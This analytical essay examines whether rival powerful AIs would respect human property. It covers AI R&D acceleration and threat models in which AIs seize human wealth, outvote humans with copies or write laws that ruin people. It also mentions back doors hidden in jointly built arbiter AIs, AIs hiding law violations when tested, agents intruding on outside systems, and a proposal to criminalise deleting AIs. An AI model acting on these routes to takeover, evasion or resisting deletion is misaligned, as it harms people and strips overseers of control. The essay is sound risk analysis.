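He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do the research, doubling software efficiency lets twice as many researchers run on the same chips. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of researchers, and progress keeps accelerating. When r is below 1, progress tapers off. Estimates put r below 1 for soybean yields but between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors.

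Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. His final figure is much lower because that research also got more chips and data every year. In an explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data. He says you can discover new facts about chess while sitting in a room, but not about geography.

Newer evidence makes his figure look low. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further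 acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

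In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up research labour if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more chips as well as better software, so software research must have sped up by more than the overall pace, perhaps two to three times. That research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, AI must be speeding up the labour by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. If this speed-up keeps reinforcing itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

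The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI research at Anthropic is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

Reasoning models could explain at least part of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, and the speedup seemed to come from these models, which had improved two to three times as fast as others. A new type of model could raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

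These findings don't refute Assadi, because a doubled pace is not an explosion and Anthropic is still adding chips. AI could make researchers much faster even if r were below 1. But his estimate implies at least a 90% chance that fixed chips, scarce data or some other obstacle would prevent an explosion. It is hard to be that confident now that METR has looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones for the coming year.

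Fast progress could still leave several rivals if all the leading companies sped up together. METR examined only one company. A company that starts three months ahead of another and moves twice as fast will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the slower company's pace. Assadi told AXRP that 20 AIs improving very fast would be more dangerous than slow progress, but less dangerous than a single AI improving that fast. He puts the risk of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk comes from one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, outgrowing the rest of the economy.

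Rapid AI progress is a problem even if there are still many AIs, because they need time to acquire property. Current law treats an AI as its owner's property, and Assadi doesn't think a model like Claude 4.5 Opus should own anything, since he would reserve ownership for AIs with lasting goals. If the law changed tomorrow, and AIs started with 1% as much wealth as humans and doubled it every year while human wealth stayed constant, it would take about ten years for the human share of total wealth to fall below the 9.75% in the illustration above.

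## Whether AIs could protect AI property and take human property

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI might not see a theft from humans as a threat to its own savings. The hope that AIs will leave human property alone depends on the assumption that it would. If you watched a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief or refuse to do business with him. Similarly, two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. An AI that seized a human's land and kept all its contracts with other AIs would not be contradicting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect every AI to prefer this arrangement to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates own almost everything.

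The farmer never signed a contract with the hen, but people draw similar lines even between humans who live under the same law. A restaurant that overcharges tourists can keep its local customers for decades, even if they all know, because they can't become tourists in their own city. European governments also honoured treaties with one another while taking land from peoples they excluded from their law.

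In the last chapter's illustration, robbing humans gave each AI a 5% chance of being robbed later and cost it another 5% of its wealth through disruption. This protected humans as long as they owned no more than 9.75% of all wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that both numbers would be close to zero. If each were 0.1%, humans could safely own only about 0.2%.

### Checking instead of guessing

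People judge one another's honesty largely by past conduct, so a known thief loses business. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may not need to rely on past conduct, because they could inspect each other's minds. An AI that had just robbed humans could show other AIs that it had no plans to rob them. If minds are too hard to read, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI to look after both their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they think AIs would gain enormously from being certain that a partner would keep a deal.

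Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Bargaining theory gives two main reasons why even rational parties fail to agree, and he expects both to affect AIs. One is private information. An AI that opens its mind to prove that it will keep a truce may also reveal where its defences are weak and what terms it would settle for. The other is the commitment problem, since an AI that is honest today might change its plans next year. He also points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. One party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI, which he calls a "treaty bot", and a weaker party might lack the skill to find it.

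These are good reasons to doubt that many AIs would act as one, but the objection about the hen requires only that each AI expects the others to leave AI property alone. People manage to respect one another's property without reading minds. Assadi argues that if AIs still have to predict each other from past behaviour, they will be careful about whom they rob. That is true only if robbing humans makes an AI look more likely to rob AIs, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

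AIs could also inspect each other in a cruder way, without understanding a neural network. Assadi told AXRP that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they committed fraud. An AI could do this with a copy of a possible partner. If the copy cheated in none of 1,000 independent tests, the partner would probably cheat in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations.

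But the copy might realise it was being tested, and an AI planning one enormous betrayal could behave perfectly until then. Handing over a copy is also risky, because a rival could put it to work or search it for weaknesses. AIs might therefore test one another on small deals long before they trusted one another with important ones.

If Assadi is right about treaty bots, humans could even benefit a little. An AI too weak to inspect a treaty bot is in much the same position as a person, and has a similar reason to prefer a legal system it can understand.

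### Which AIs would be next

Filan suggested a rule that protected only owners who still did useful work. Assadi replied that the A models, the weakest of his three grades of AI, would fear such a rule because better models will one day replace them.

An A model's fear of that rule should depend on how long it expects to stay useful. Suppose it lives off the income from its wealth and values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the AIs divide up the human share h, its wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h), but under the new rule it loses everything when it becomes useless after n years. The first n years of a permanent income are worth 1 − 0.9^n of the whole, so it gains only if

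0.9^n < h.

If humans own 5% of all wealth, the AI must expect to stay useful for more than 28 years for the rule to be worth having. The threshold falls to about seven years if humans own half, and to just over one year if they own 90%. AI companies now replace their best models within about a year, so on these assumptions, most AIs should worry about a rule against useless owners unless humans still own nearly everything. Assadi's reply is therefore stronger here than Filan's objection suggests.

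Filan wondered whether AI improvement might eventually stop, so that nothing better would replace the best AIs. Assadi answered that an AI can also lose its job because tastes change. He gave the example of Silly Bandz, the animal-shaped rubber wristbands that children wore when he was 12. The AIs best at making them might have no work once everyone wanted slap bracelets.

Assadi also raised the possibility that an AI might never become obsolete if someone could keep upgrading it, and asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade than humans, since engineers can keep a record of an AI's training, look at all its neurons and design it from the start with later changes in mind. Assadi suggested that a digital copy of a human brain would share some of those advantages, and Filan conceded that AI design so far has mostly made systems bigger and more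 confusing.

An AI may also want to preserve its goal rather than itself. If an AI that wants paperclips can build a cleverer AI that also wants them, it can give its savings to that successor instead of keeping them for its own retirement. It would then have much less reason to protect owners who don't work. But it would have to be sure that its successor really wanted paperclips, and human developers have the same difficulty with the AIs they build. If it didn't trust its successor, it would still have reason to fear losing its savings once it stopped working.

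All of this assumes that AIs would rob owners for being useless, but they could instead rob them for being human. An obsolete A model is still an AI, so a rule that gave property rights to all AIs and no humans would not threaten it. Assadi counts this rule among the main alternatives to keeping human property law, and his three grades don't help much against it. The A models have reason to object only if they think the stronger AIs would later change the rule to exclude them.

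### Amazon and the ice cream seller

AIs might also protect property only for those skilled enough at making and keeping agreements. Humans left ants out of their economy, and Filan suggested that AIs might develop forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as a joint-stock company is beyond a dog. Assadi replied that the human economy already contains gaps like this. A man selling ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's legal structures or software, and might not after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. In Assadi's view, owners get whatever property rights they can understand, as long as both sides began in the same system.

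But the police also protect the ice cream seller. Amazon is far richer than he is, but the government is stronger than Amazon. A more worrying comparison is a town where Amazon employs the police and appoints the judges. The ice cream seller there would depend on other companies thinking that an attack on him threatened them too. Powerful AIs would be in roughly Amazon's position in that town if they enforced the law themselves.

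Filan also objected that animals understand a right as simple as the right not to die, and people don't grant it to them. Assadi replied that animals kill one another all the time, so there is no shared rule against killing for people to break. He thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals lived peacefully. But he also argued that the strong hold back because they fear someone stronger, and that fear should work whether or not the victim follows the rule. If the victim must also behave well, human property would be less safe in a world where people often attacked or cheated AIs. Assadi said he was "not at all optimistic" about humans who carried out a lot of anti-AI terrorism.

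### A line that everyone can see

Katja Grace worried that an obvious dividing line would make a minority easier to rob, because each looter could count on the others to join in and nobody else would expect to be next. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States in 1942. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast for camps. Many had to sell their farms and shops for a fraction of their value. Although the country was also at war with Germany and Italy, it never removed Americans of German or Italian ancestry as a group. Other Americans went on buying farms and opening shops, since most of them knew that nobody would mistake them for Japanese.

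Assadi draws a different lesson from Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller initially supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews until the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed the Nazis would define Jews by religion, as he did, but they went by ancestry.

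The two cases are consistent with Grace's account. Looting frightens bystanders more when they can't be sure who belongs to the target group. There would be few doubtful cases between humans and AIs unless somebody created them, because an AI can presumably tell a human from another AI within seconds, and no AI has human ancestors.

Grace and Hanson both advise people to make the line between AIs and humans less obvious, and so both want a mixed society. Grace thinks it would be terrible to build a clear division into society from the start, for instance by giving AIs and humans different laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson says people should make the difference between "them" and "us" less prominent than other differences, and minimise the ways institutions formally treat the two groups differently.

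Suppose AIs hold 60% of the shares in a power company and humans hold the other 40%. If the share register records which owners are human, an AI that controls it could transfer the human shares within hours. If everyone invests through funds with both human and AI customers, the AI would first have to work out which customers are human, and might seize some AIs' savings by mistake. But a powerful AI could probably trace the owners if the shares were valuable enough, so a society that mixes humans and AIs would have to protect human property mainly through alliances.

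An AI with a human business partner has a reason to oppose a plan to rob humans. That reason is weaker if the partner contributes only money, because the business can run as before when someone else takes the partner's shares. So such partnerships protect humans best while humans are still useful, but the property argument was supposed to protect them after they no longer are.

It also conflicts with some ways of keeping AIs under control. A law that lets people switch off an AI, or requires an AI to identify itself in every conversation, treats AIs as a separate class. If people repealed all such laws to blur the distinction between AIs and humans, they would have fewer ways to stop a dangerous AI while they still could. Neither Hanson's advice nor Grace's covers how to weigh these risks.

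Assadi would start with the most visible legal difference, that humans own AIs. He thinks AIs without rights are more likely to see themselves as one side, as slaves have done. In 1804, after the Haitian revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti. He spared Polish soldiers who had deserted the French army, so even then, changing sides could matter more than being white.

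Assadi also points out that most natural divisions in the world never lead to war, and expects that many coalitions would contain both humans and AIs. But he worries about a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meeting human society. Rapid progress could produce something like that, and so could a decision to keep powerful AIs inside a few companies' data centres until they are ready.

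### What present AIs favour

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models prefer what other language models write. The study collected advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five models wrote their own versions. GPT-4 first reduced each advertisement to a plain list of features, so that the models could describe the same product without seeing the original prose.

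The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to put in a literature review and which film to buy. The researchers did not tell the models who had written each description, and showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first. They also asked research assistants to choose without knowing who had written each description.

| Description | AI writer | Humans chose the AI's version | Models chose the AI's version |
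|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with human choices helps show whether the AI's version was just better. If it was, people should have chosen it too, and for products they usually didn't. But only 13 people took part, with six judging each type of text, and they were not real customers. The gap between AI and human preferences is convincing for products, moderate for abstracts and inconsistent for films.

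Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that the models were never told which texts were written by AI, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. They may have preferred a style common in AI writing, just as a reader who likes short sentences will prefer some authors without knowing who they are.

Each model might also have been favouring its own writing. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing Laurito and colleagues' data, and found that the models mostly shared one taste. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. A model favoured its own text by only about 2 percentage points more than this shared taste would predict, which could easily be chance. A preference of 5 points would very probably have shown up in the data. Żatuchin has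 a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AIs describe brands, but anyone can repeat his calculations from the public data.

A shared taste fits the objection about the hen better than five separate tastes would, because it extends across competing companies. But the taste is for a style of writing, which people can borrow. People who ask GPT-4 to write their advertisements therefore have an advantage over people who write their own.

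Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied whether models favour résumés that resemble their own output. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) cites a finding that models chose résumés they had written over equivalent human ones 67–82% of the time. It also reports that evaluators favoured certain models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an AI judge rated unlabelled AI short stories above human ones, while human judges did not.

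Experiments that do tell models who is who have less consistent results. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the correct answers. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on which would do better next. In 2024, eight models generally said that they trusted human experts more, but tended to bet on the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time, although the human was the better forecaster in half the trials. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. These newer models were much better at betting on the stronger forecaster and had only a faint preference for algorithms.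 When asked directly, they no longer said that they trusted humans much more, and sometimes said that they trusted the algorithm more.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models gave in to a majority 13.3% of the time when it was presented as human and 17.4% of the time when it was presented as fellow AIs. The effect was much larger in a well-known experiment on people, where conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participants' own group. Models also conformed slightly more to their own model family than to another, but this difference could have been due to chance.

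In one experiment, the distinction between humans and AIs helped humans. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) randomly divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them share out rewards, with a larger share for one group meaning a smaller share for the other. The agents favoured their own group over other agents. This bias disappeared when they learned that the other group was human, though it could return if they were unsure whether that was true. If AIs have learned to treat humans well, they may need to know who is human in order to do so, and Hanson's advice to make the distinction less prominent could backfire.

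None of these models had property to protect or would have received a share of the loot, so their choices are weak evidence of whether future AIs would rob humans. Developers can also change such habits quickly, deliberately or not, as the change between 2024 and 2026 shows. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents intruded on outside computer systems. Those systems belonged to people and their organisations, so the incidents cannot show whether AIs would have treated another AI's property any better.

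A preference for AI-written text could still affect human safety indirectly. Laurito and colleagues describe a speculative future in which AI agents do business for themselves and ordinary people no longer have access to the best models. If the agents keep preferring offers written by other AIs, they may gradually stop trading with people, even if none of them intends to exclude anyone. Fewer AIs would then have human trading partners to defend, and the division between AIs and humans would become clearer every year.

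## Human courts and governments as neutral ground

AIs that no longer bought anything from people might still need someone to settle their disputes. Suppose two AIs share a power line, and each accuses the other of drawing more electricity than it paid for. Neither will accept a judge that the other built, but both might accept a human court, even one less capable than they are. The court belongs to neither side, it already exists, both AIs know its rules, and it is too weak to seize the power line for itself.

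If AIs treated property as a focal point, they would spare human owners without needing them. Rival AIs do need a neutral arbiter, however, because they have disputes with each other that a single AI with no competitors would not have.

### What a neutral party could provide

Courts and governments could provide AIs with three different services, and an AI might want one without the others.

The most obvious way human courts could be useful to rival AIs is by settling disputes. A court's rulings can matter even if it has no army. Suppose two of ten AIs quarrel and the other eight want to support whichever is in the right. They might split evenly if left to judge for themselves. Once a court rules, all eight know which one to support, and the loser would be foolish to fight nine opponents.

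Another service is recording who owns what. Someone buying a warehouse checks the land register to confirm that the seller owns it and that no bank has a claim on it. AIs that bought buildings or lent money would want the same assurance, and a single shared register would serve them better than several that disagreed.

The third is legitimacy, the general acceptance that a decision is binding, even among those who lose by it. Greif and Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, note that legitimacy leads people to obey without the threat of force, which makes governing cheaper. An AI that wanted to run a city of a million people would probably spend less by getting the elected council's approval than by stationing robots throughout the city to enforce its orders.

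But that only gives the AI a reason to want human approval while it needs human obedience. After that, human approval matters only if other AIs respect it. Yooin Song, an independent researcher, argues in a self-published essay, *The Many Kings Problem*, that they could. Song reasons that no calculation can settle who should have the last word, so AIs might give it to humans as an easy way to stop arguing. Song also claims that people will survive because AIs would have to agree unanimously to get rid of them and never could. This is much less plausible, because one AI with the right weapon could kill everyone without the others' agreement.

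### AIs as users of the law

AIs may well find human law convenient. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agents buy market data, license a patent and sue a supplier that fails to deliver. Agents can't yet sue in their own names, but websites already let them hire people to act for them. Legislators could allow agents to sue directly with a single statute.

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) wants a much larger role for the law. In *Against Coercion*, she proposes a social contract between humans and AIs that would make deleting an AI a crime and give each AI ownership of the computing power it runs on and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. She argues that AIs would value this contract because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. In her view, if one AI tried to take over, the other AIs and humans would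 all want to stop it, and the AIs would be quick enough to succeed.

That is a good reason for AIs to resist anyone trying to rule everyone, but an AI that seized only human farms would not threaten the others in the same way. Sekatskaya adds that AIs depend on people to maintain power grids, supply chains and legal institutions. She accepts that robots might eventually do all the physical work, although she thinks a war to replace people would still be a needless risk. She doesn't separately explain why AIs would need humans to run the legal institutions, since AIs could need law and still prefer to staff the courts themselves.

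### The magistrate that Genoa hired

Rivals have sometimes brought in a weaker outsider to keep the peace. Two powerful clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, competed for control of the Italian port of Genoa and fought civil wars from 1164 to 1169 and from 1189 to 1194. During the second war, the city hired a podestà, an outsider who served as judge, administrator and military commander. He kept order in 1191, but the fighting resumed when his term ended.

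In 1194, the German emperor demanded Genoa's help in conquering Sicily, and his agent proposed another podestà. The clans accepted, partly because neither could risk defying the emperor while fighting the other. They later threw off the emperor's control but went on hiring outsiders, usually for a year at a time.

The economist Avner Greif (1994), in *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution*, treats Genoa's political system as an agreement that the clans needed their own reasons to keep, because nobody above them could enforce it. A podestà stronger than the clans could have made himself dictator, and one with no soldiers could not have stopped a war. In his account, the system worked because the podestà was weaker than either clan but strong enough to decide a fight between them.

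Suppose two clans each have a strength of 10, the podestà has 3, and the stronger side always wins. If one clan attacks the other, the podestà and the attacked clan together have 13 and defeat it, so neither clan attacks. The podestà can't seize the city, because he would lose to either clan. The attacked clan has to fight too, because the podestà won't fight the attacker alone. But if one clan's strength grows to 14, it can beat the other clan and the podestà together, and he can no longer keep the peace.

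His weakness also made him hard to bribe. A clan could promise him a fortune for helping it win, but after the victory it would pay him no more than it would cost to fight him, which wasn't much, so he did better to take his salary. Genoa added strict rules to keep him neutral. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, trade, buy property or even socialise there. Auditors examined his conduct for 15 days after his term, and a good reputation could win him a post in another city.

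Genoa's long-distance trade grew by about 3% a year before the city adopted the podestà system, and by at least 6% a year in the two decades after. The podestà was probably not the only cause of the faster growth. The system lasted until 1339, but the clans never disarmed, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the 200 years after it broke down. In Verona, the della Scala family turned the office of podestà into a permanent lordship.

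The podestà got generous pay and a good reference, then went home with no lasting claim to anything in Genoa. Ordinary Genoese, who had to live among the clans permanently, are a closer match for most humans. They shared in the peace and the trade, and some grew rich. They owed their position partly to the podestà, but also to their own strength, because the clans competed for their support and enough of them were armed that they had long had a say over taxes.

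Genoa's creditors also didn't rely on anyone's neutrality. After Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, the city could not repay its debts, so it handed over tax revenues to the families who had lent it money. They organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which protected its members' wealth even when factions fought over the government. Machiavelli explained that whoever took power had to respect the bank because it had arms, money and influence.

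Humans would be less suitable as neutral judges than Genoa's podestà, for two reasons. First, they would be too weak to decide most fights. If two AIs each had a strength of about 1,000 and humans had 3, humans could decide a fight only when the AIs were within 0.3% of each other. Second, humans have too much at stake. Genoa kept its podestà neutral by forbidding him to own anything in the city, whereas humans own most of what the AIs would be arguing about. An AI might trust a human judge to settle its dispute with another AI, but not its dispute with a human landowner.

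### The emperors that the shoguns kept

Japan's emperors show that an institution with almost no force of its own can last for centuries. In 1185, the warrior Minamoto Yoritomo won a civil war and set up a military government. Sagers's *Power, Legitimacy, and the Japanese Emperor* reports that the emperor made him shogun and let him rule in the emperor's name. In return, Yoritomo promised to keep tax revenue flowing to the aristocratic landlords in Kyoto. Four centuries later, Toyotomi Hideyoshi was strong enough to unite Japan by force, but he still took a title and a surname from the court.

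The court could offer warriors the backing of a dynasty older than any that even a shogun could found. The emperors claimed descent from the Sun Goddess, and official histories from the eighth century recorded the family tree.

In exchange, the imperial family survived nearly 700 years of military rule and usually received an income. But it had to accept the warriors' terms. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who founded the last line of shoguns, let the emperor grant titles only to people the shogun endorsed. A law of 1615 required the emperor to devote himself to scholarship and poetry. In 1627, the shogun's government cancelled an emperor's permission for some monks to wear purple robes because he hadn't consulted it.

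Rivalry among the warriors did not reliably help the emperors. In the fourteenth century, two branches of the imperial family claimed the throne, and warriors fought one another in the name of different emperors for more than 50 years. During the civil wars that began in 1467, the court became so poor that Go-Kashiwabara, who became emperor in 1500, had to wait until 1521 for his enthronement ceremony. The court was better off once Hideyoshi had defeated his rivals and could afford to be generous.

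Besides, the main beneficiaries were the emperor and his courtiers. A peasant who revered the emperor still paid taxes to whichever warrior controlled the land. If AIs kept a few hundred human judges in comfort to get their signatures, we could infer very little about how the AIs would treat the other eight billion people.

Greif and Rubin's *Endogenous Political Legitimacy* describes how rulers and the people who give them legitimacy both gain by cooperating, but a ruler may seek legitimacy elsewhere if their aims diverge too far. When the Pope refused to annul Henry VIII's marriage, Henry had Parliament recognise him as head of the English Church. AIs might similarly respect human courts until the courts refused them something important.

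### A faster arbiter

Human courts may be too slow to serve as neutral ground for AIs. A lawsuit can take years, and two AIs might make a million deals while they waited for a hearing. The judge might also be unable to follow a dispute about a chip that no human understands. The AIs could instead design a better judge together, just as they might jointly build an enforcer.

Assadi's worry about back doors in treaty bots would also apply to an AI judge, whereas none of the AIs designed the human courts. A human court could leave routine disputes to faster systems and hear only final appeals. Song concedes that emergencies would have to be settled at machine speed, but the question of who has final authority might wait a few months.

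However, the AIs could use an old AI model as the judge instead of designing a new one. They would all have copies of it and would have tested it on 10,000 past cases. It would be quick, cheap and too weak to threaten anyone, and it would own nothing. In most of these ways, it would be more like Genoa's podestà than a human court is.

A human judge may also be easier to influence. A powerful AI could study everything she has written and fit its arguments to her habits, or it could threaten her family. Her AI assistants might not be independent either. Kolt notes that some American judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. He also warns that legal AIs are likely to be built on a handful of models, so one model's biases could affect many courts at once.

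Companies with no connection to England often agree to settle disputes in English courts, because neither side wants to sue in the other's home country. If rival AIs used human courts in the same way, inertia would probably be the courts' best protection. Each AI would prefer a replacement that suited it, and they would presumably keep using the human court while they argued. But two AIs could name a new arbiter in their next contract without asking anyone else. Leaving a shared land register would be harder, because a new one would be of little use until most other AIs had switched to it too.

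### Changing the law from within

AIs could also leave human courts in place but change the laws those courts apply. Legislators are already giving them opportunities to do this. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a ChatGPT-written law about water meters, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft national laws. Kolt points out that AIs may have to obey the laws they write, which would give them a reason to write lenient ones. His example is an AI that loosens cryptocurrency rules to make its own transactions easier. Anthropic has invited its models to help write their own rules, and it lists several of them as authors on the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

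A law could ruin people without mentioning their property. Kolt worries that AIs might set standards of care that no human could meet, and that AI enforcers might catch every violation. Suppose a new safety code requires landowners to check 1,000 soil sensors every second. An AI can do this easily, but a farmer who can't afford an AI can't comply. Within a year, he loses the farm to fines, without any AI having stolen it.

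If AIs could vote, they might not need to be so subtle. An AI that made a billion copies of itself could outvote any country's human citizens and then tax away their savings. Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count AIs that can multiply like this. The law professor Simon Chesterman opposes making AIs legal persons now, but in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) he suggests that the question may eventually be "whether they will recognize us".

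Rivalry offers some protection here, because AIs would watch the laws that other AIs draft. If one of them wrote itself a tax exemption, its competitors would have a strong reason to object. But they would have much less reason to object to a law that helped all AIs at the expense of humans, such as the rule about soil sensors.

Kolt's own answer is to build AIs that obey the law because they regard it as binding, rather than breaking it whenever the benefit outweighs the fine. He suggests that developers could be required to make compliance with the law more explicit in the documents that guide their models, and that some AIs could check whether others comply. He admits this would be difficult, since AIs often know when someone is testing them and might hide their violations. An AI that really felt bound by the law would also accept a constitution that reserved certain changes for a human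 vote. But people would then be safe mainly because the AIs had good aims, which could protect them even without rivalry.

### Institutions that keep their form

The third objection applies even if no AI plots against people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices, and they can strike, leave or rebel if it treats them too badly. If AIs did all the work and produced most of the revenue, the government could neglect people without suffering for it. Elections and courts might continue, but politicians and judges would have less and less reason to care what happened to ordinary people.

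Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the law could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans". A judge might receive a 40,000-page argument from each side, read her AI clerk's two-page summaries, and sign the judgment the clerk recommends. The AIs may value her signature because it settles their dispute. But if a man lost his house in her court, she couldn't tell him why, and he might have no other way to find out.

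One reply is that people could have AI lawyers to explain the law and argue for them. This would help a great deal if the lawyers were loyal and as capable as the ones on the other side. But poor clients already tend to get less of a lawyer's time than rich ones, and humans might be much poorer than the AI systems they face in court.

An institution that has lost its power can become important again. In 1868, opponents of Japan's last shogun overthrew his government and restored the emperor as sovereign, after centuries in which emperors had held little power. Rivalry helped the emperor because the shogun's enemies needed a higher authority to appeal to, but ministers made most of the decisions in his name. Human courts might also regain some influence if one AI needed their support against another, though that AI would probably expect something in return.

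### Which people it would protect

Serving as neutral ground for rival AIs is unlikely to keep humans in political control. Rivals obey an arbiter only while they prefer its rulings to the alternatives, so its power depends on them. If a human court banned AIs from copying themselves, for instance, they would probably soon stop using it.

The need for neutral ground also gives AIs little reason to keep everyone alive. Even if ten AIs insisted on human judges, they would need very few. They would need many more people if they accepted only judges chosen by a large electorate, but it is hard to see why they would require that.

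Property has the best prospect of protection, because a shared register could protect even owners who do nothing for the AIs. If the same register lists people's houses and the AIs' data centres, an AI that falsifies the entry for a house gives the others reason to worry about their data centres. This protection would last only until the AIs agreed on a register of their own, because they could then copy their entries into it within minutes and leave the houses out.

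## When one of the rivals cares about people

The replies so far assume that AIs have selfish reasons to protect people, and each of those reasons could stop applying. Another reply is that if there are several powerful AIs, at least one may value people for their own sake and defend them against the rest, even if people have no bargaining power.

Some animals have defenders of this kind. Charities buy rainforest and pay rangers to guard elephants. In 2010, Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over whaling in the Antarctic. The court ruled against Japan in 2014, and Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt. It returned a year later with a smaller quota, and stopped whaling there only in 2019. Australia helped the whales, but slowly, and nobody expected it to go to war for them.

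### How likely a defender is

Suppose there are ten AIs, and each has a 10% chance of caring about people. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them cares is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one does is about 65%. With a single AI, it would be only 10%.

But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, and a company that falls behind copies whichever design is winning, so a flaw that stops one AI from caring about people would probably turn up in the others. If the ten AIs came from only three training methods, and AIs trained by the same method either all cared or all didn't, the chance of at least one defender would be 27%. With a single method, it would be 10%, the same as with a single AI.

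Shared flaws are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when AI agents are too alike, they can all fail at once, and their failure looks like agreement. Ten AIs with the same mistaken idea of what caring about people meant could inspect one another and all report that the others cared. Their developers would find this reassuring, even though the reports would be weak evidence.

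Similarity among the AIs is bad for people if one defender is enough to protect them, but it can be good if they need several. The table compares ten independent AIs with ten that all turn out alike.

| Number of AIs that must care | Chance if independent | Chance if all alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 10% |

So the 65% is encouraging only if one AI, or perhaps two, could keep people safe from all the others.

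### Whether one defender is enough

An AI that cared about people might be able to protect them without fighting, by offering its rivals a little computing power or energy in return for leaving the Earth its sunlight. Rivals that would not give up the sunlight for nothing might still sell it, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, Bernard Arnault would not give away $77 but might well sell something for that price. The deal would be between AIs, so it would be as reliable as any other deal between them.

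This also weakens the objection about the farmer and the hen. Someone who would take eggs from a wild bird's nest may still leave the farmer's hens alone to avoid a quarrel with the farmer. If one AI treated harm to people as harm to itself, any agreement among the AIs that left people out would also leave out that AI's interests.

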